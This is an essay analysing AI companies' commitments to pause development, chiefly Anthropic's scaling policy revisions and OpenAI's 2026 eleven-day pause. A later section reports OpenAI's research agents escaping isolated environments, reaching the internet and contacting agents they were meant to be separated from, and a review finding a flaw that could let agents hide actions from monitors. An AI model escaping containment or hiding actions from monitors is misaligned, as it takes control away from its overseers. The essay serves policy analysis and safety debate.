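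In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy, which it said it was adopting unilaterally. In a footnote to the 2023 policy, Anthropic also said that catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for its own models to pose such a risk.

Anthropic later softened this position. Mengesha describes a clause that allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without them, which he considers a relaxation of the company's commitments. But Anthropic kept its main pledge, and in May 2025 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

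### What the promise did before anyone had to pause

The promise to pause affected Anthropic's practices long before it could stop development. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer show that its newest model was too weak to help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Its policy required it to treat such a model as if it had reached the threshold, so it applied the level 3 safeguards, including classifiers. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of the policy, says it did this at reasonable cost.

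Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR devise such policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, gives a fuller account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where he speaks only for himself. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick without the policy, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. This is useful evidence that a promise can change a company's behaviour, although it comes from an insider and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy. A critic who replied to the post thought that about ten hours of effort would still get past any company's safeguards, so they would barely delay a serious weapon-maker, but admitted to having spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

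The promise also caused problems before it required a pause. The next levels seemed to require protecting model weights from government spies, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that within about two years except by pausing development, potentially for years. If Anthropic's testers had concluded that a model had reached one of those levels, the finding would have done the company enormous damage. He describes heavy pressure to find that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments.

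A promise to pause development has a serious weakness when the developer runs the tests that determine whether it must pause. The more the developer would lose by pausing, the more reason it has to run easy tests or interpret the results generously. A board that wants honest tests may therefore have to accept a milder penalty for failing them or have someone else do the testing.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

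Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic kept an ambitious list of safeguards as a recommendation for the whole industry, but wrote in the policy that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research.

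Anthropic also said in its announcement that the danger thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. It no longer expected this, because the evidence was so unclear and American politics was moving towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND describes the highest of its five security levels as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

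Anthropic retained some promises to delay. An appendix to version 3.0 covers three situations, two of which involve "highly capable" models, currently defined as models that could double the pace of AI progress compared with 2018–2024.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
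| Every rival that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard, whatever its models can do, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic seems to expect. In that case, the company promises only to explain itself by publishing a risk report every three to six months. If its case for continuing depends heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but this was never in doubt and is not a commitment that outsiders can hold the company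 to.

### The critics' reply

Many readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought Anthropic had broken its word. In the comments, one critic reported more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had said the policy bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast. The critic argued that if the company could rewrite the policy whenever it disliked the consequences, it had never committed to anything. Another commenter wrote that people had chosen careers based on the promise. Some complained that the discussion ignored how much money Anthropic's leaders stood to make by continuing.

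Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, particularly if other developers made no similar commitments, but he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression it gave. He also says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. In his view, these policies were mainly a way to build support for regulation, and a voluntary pause was never a central aim.

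Karnofsky quotes an escape clause that METR proposed in 2023, under which a developer could keep going if its rivals' work had become unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic could have kept its old pledge to pause until it had to make that announcement. Karnofsky thought this would have backfired because, with the evidence still ambiguous, the announcement would have alarmed hardly anyone, and other companies would have learned that they could drop such promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient.

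The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments", but gives it credit for saying so openly instead of quietly breaking them later. That seems fair, since in 2023 the company said publicly that other developers' dangerous models would not excuse its own, and much of what it now promises depends on other developers. Whether it was wrong to change its mind is a separate question that depends on what a pause by one developer would achieve.

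### Pausing alone and pausing together

Suppose a developer's next model really is dangerous, and so are its rivals' next models. The table gives invented net benefits to society, compared with everybody continuing development.

| | Rivals pause | Rivals continue |
|---|---|---|
| We pause | +40 | −8 |
| We continue | +10 | 0 |

If all developers pause, they have time to fix the problem. If one pauses alone, careless rivals take the lead and it loses its influence over how the technology develops, which is worse than if it had carried on. The −8 for pausing alone represents this argument, which Anthropic makes.

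If progress is slow and the models are harmless, a shared pause loses 3 because everyone has to wait for better products. A lone pause loses only 1, since customers can use a rival's model in the meantime.

Under the limits used earlier, a loss of at most 3 and a gain of at least 10 in some future, the shared pause is low-regret. The lone pause is not, because it loses in both futures. The engineers might do the same thing in both cases, and only the rivals' behaviour differs. The contrast is sharper when the tests are vague. If a model the testers cannot clear has only a 10% chance of being dangerous, nine pauses in ten will be unnecessary. A shared pause is still worth 1.3 on average (0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 3), while a lone one is worth −1.7.

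Minimax regret, more surprisingly, favors pausing if a developer has no idea what its rivals will do, because pausing has the smaller maximum regret. Continuing has a regret of 30 if rivals pause, whereas pausing has a regret of 8 if they continue and at most 3 in the slow future. The case for continuing depends on removing the "Rivals pause" column, which Karnofsky more or less does. He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off holding back but each gains by continuing. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity and would not want to join it.

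A lone pause might also change what others do, by showing that the company believes its own warnings. Let *s* be the chance that our pause brings the rivals to a stop, perhaps because governments take notice. In the dangerous future, pausing beats continuing alongside rivals that would otherwise carry on if

40*s* − 8(1 − *s*) > 0

which requires *s* to be above one in six. Karnofsky evidently thinks the chance is lower at present. He expects that a pause now would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. One of his critics replied that political will is partly up to the companies, and that Anthropic could do more to create it by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Both could be right, since the chance that a pause would persuade anyone depends on what the company has said beforehand.

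Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could become the right choice later, and has written a private document about when it would be. He thinks nobody can yet describe those circumstances well enough to base a promise on them. This is a reasonable worry about a badly worded promise, but while the document stays private, no outsider can tell whether its conditions have been met.

### The pauses of 2026

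Karnofsky also predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Within months, two of them had stopped some of their work, but only briefly and after incidents. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

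The September pause is the best documented. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of its research models got limited internet access through a configuration error. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it restarted on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but an 11-day pause ending on 1 October fits the date of 20 September given earlier. OpenAI resumed internal use of the models and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.

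OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. These let them escape their isolated environments, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be separated from. One flaw, in the widely used data compression tool Brotli, could have let attackers run their own code on other organisations' computers. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February without realising that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The pause therefore benefited people unconnected to OpenAI, which would count in its favour even if AI progress is slow.

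OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, but outsiders can't yet confirm that the systems are secure. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and the research group Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, 22 days after it happened, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand.

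None of these reports gives a cost, but the delay formula from the testing section gives a rough estimate. If a developer earns $50 billion a year, its next model would raise that by 10%, and the release slips by the full 11 days, the developer loses about $151 million in revenue. If customers value the improvement at twice its price, society loses about $301 million. The pause then breaks even if it reduces the chance of a $10 billion accident by about three percentage points. It is unknown whether the pause did this, but OpenAI's agents had already used one such hole, and the company's own tests found others.

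### Why a short pause is easier to justify

A pause after an incident avoids most of what went wrong with Anthropic's promise. Everyone agrees that the agent got onto the internet, so nobody has to interpret an ambiguous biology test. The repairs are within the company's power, unlike defences against a determined foreign government. Rivals gain little in 11 days, so pausing makes sense even if they continue development.

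A short pause also achieves less. OpenAI could close the holes it found, but 11 days were not enough to learn how to stop its models from looking for more. In the loss-of-control future, the first serious incident might be irreversible, and a rule that requires a pause only after an incident would then be useless. Anthropic's old pledge was supposed to stop the company before such an incident.

A developer that paused for 11 days after each of six incidents in a year would lose 66 days. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so if it paused training after every incident, it would hardly train at all. A promise to pause after incidents therefore needs a threshold, such as an agent escaping a system meant to contain it.

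### Pacing by agreement

In the two-by-two example, the safest promise is to pause if the rivals do. A developer that makes it gains 40 when the rivals stop and loses nothing when they don't. But if every developer waits for the others to go first, nobody stops, so a promise of this kind needs a common trigger or somebody to call the pause. METR's count suggests that developers were far from having either. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve companies' policies, including Anthropic's old one. Amazon and xAI were among the four without any.

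In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreement among developers on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Of these, Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators. In its scaling policy, Anthropic suggests that third parties should eventually decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Mengesha proposes that companies post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their declared trigger was met. A bond would answer the complaint that a company can rewrite its promise for free, provided the company can't also rewrite the trigger.

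The main difficulty with promises to pause is verifying them. Karnofsky points out that a developer can barely tell how good its rivals' safeguards are, or what their unreleased models can do. A company might honour an agreement while a competitor trained in secret, and would then have paused alone without knowing it. Embedded evaluators could help, but only at companies that let them in. An agreement that leaves out one capable developer may give that developer the lead. Rivals who agree to slow down also risk breaking competition law, and customers could not turn to another developer during the pause.

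Karnofsky adds that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a general slowdown, so a developer that falls behind may find it harder to win support for one. This argument has some merit, but a company could use it every year to justify continuing. It would be more convincing if the leader said publicly what terms it would accept for a slowdown.

### The five questions

| Question | Promise to pause alone | Promise to pause if rivals do | Short pause after an incident |
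|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with what? | Deciding when the danger appears | Each developer deciding alone | Making repairs while training continues |
| In which futures does it lose, and how much? | Slow progress, by the delay; perhaps loss of control too, if careless rivals take the lead | Slow progress, by a delay to everyone's models | Slow progress, by days or weeks of delay |
| What does it cost in full? | Little at first, then possibly years of revenue | Inspections, legal risk and the shared delay | Idle staff and computers, and a later release |
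| What side effects has it? | Pressure on testers to find models safe; lost trust if the company backs out | Developers who all wait for each other; less competition | Hurried repairs; false reassurance after the restart |
| Can it be undone, and what else could the effort buy? | Easily on paper, but not the damage to trust; the company could lobby for a law instead | Yes, if the agreement has an end date; the same inspectors could audit controls | Yes, within days; the same staff could have made repairs before the incident |

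An open-ended promise to pause unilaterally is low-regret only if the developer has a clear lead or good reason to think others would follow. Anthropic's present policy covers the case of a clear lead, and that part is worth copying. A promise to pause if others do would be low-regret if developers could check on each other, but at present they mostly can't.

A short pause after a serious containment failure is probably low-regret for a large developer, even if its rivals do nothing. A company could promise one in advance and name the incidents that would trigger it, so that managers don't have to argue about whether to pause during an emergency. It should also say what has to be fixed before work resumes and let an outside evaluator check the repairs first, a step OpenAI skipped when it restarted in October.
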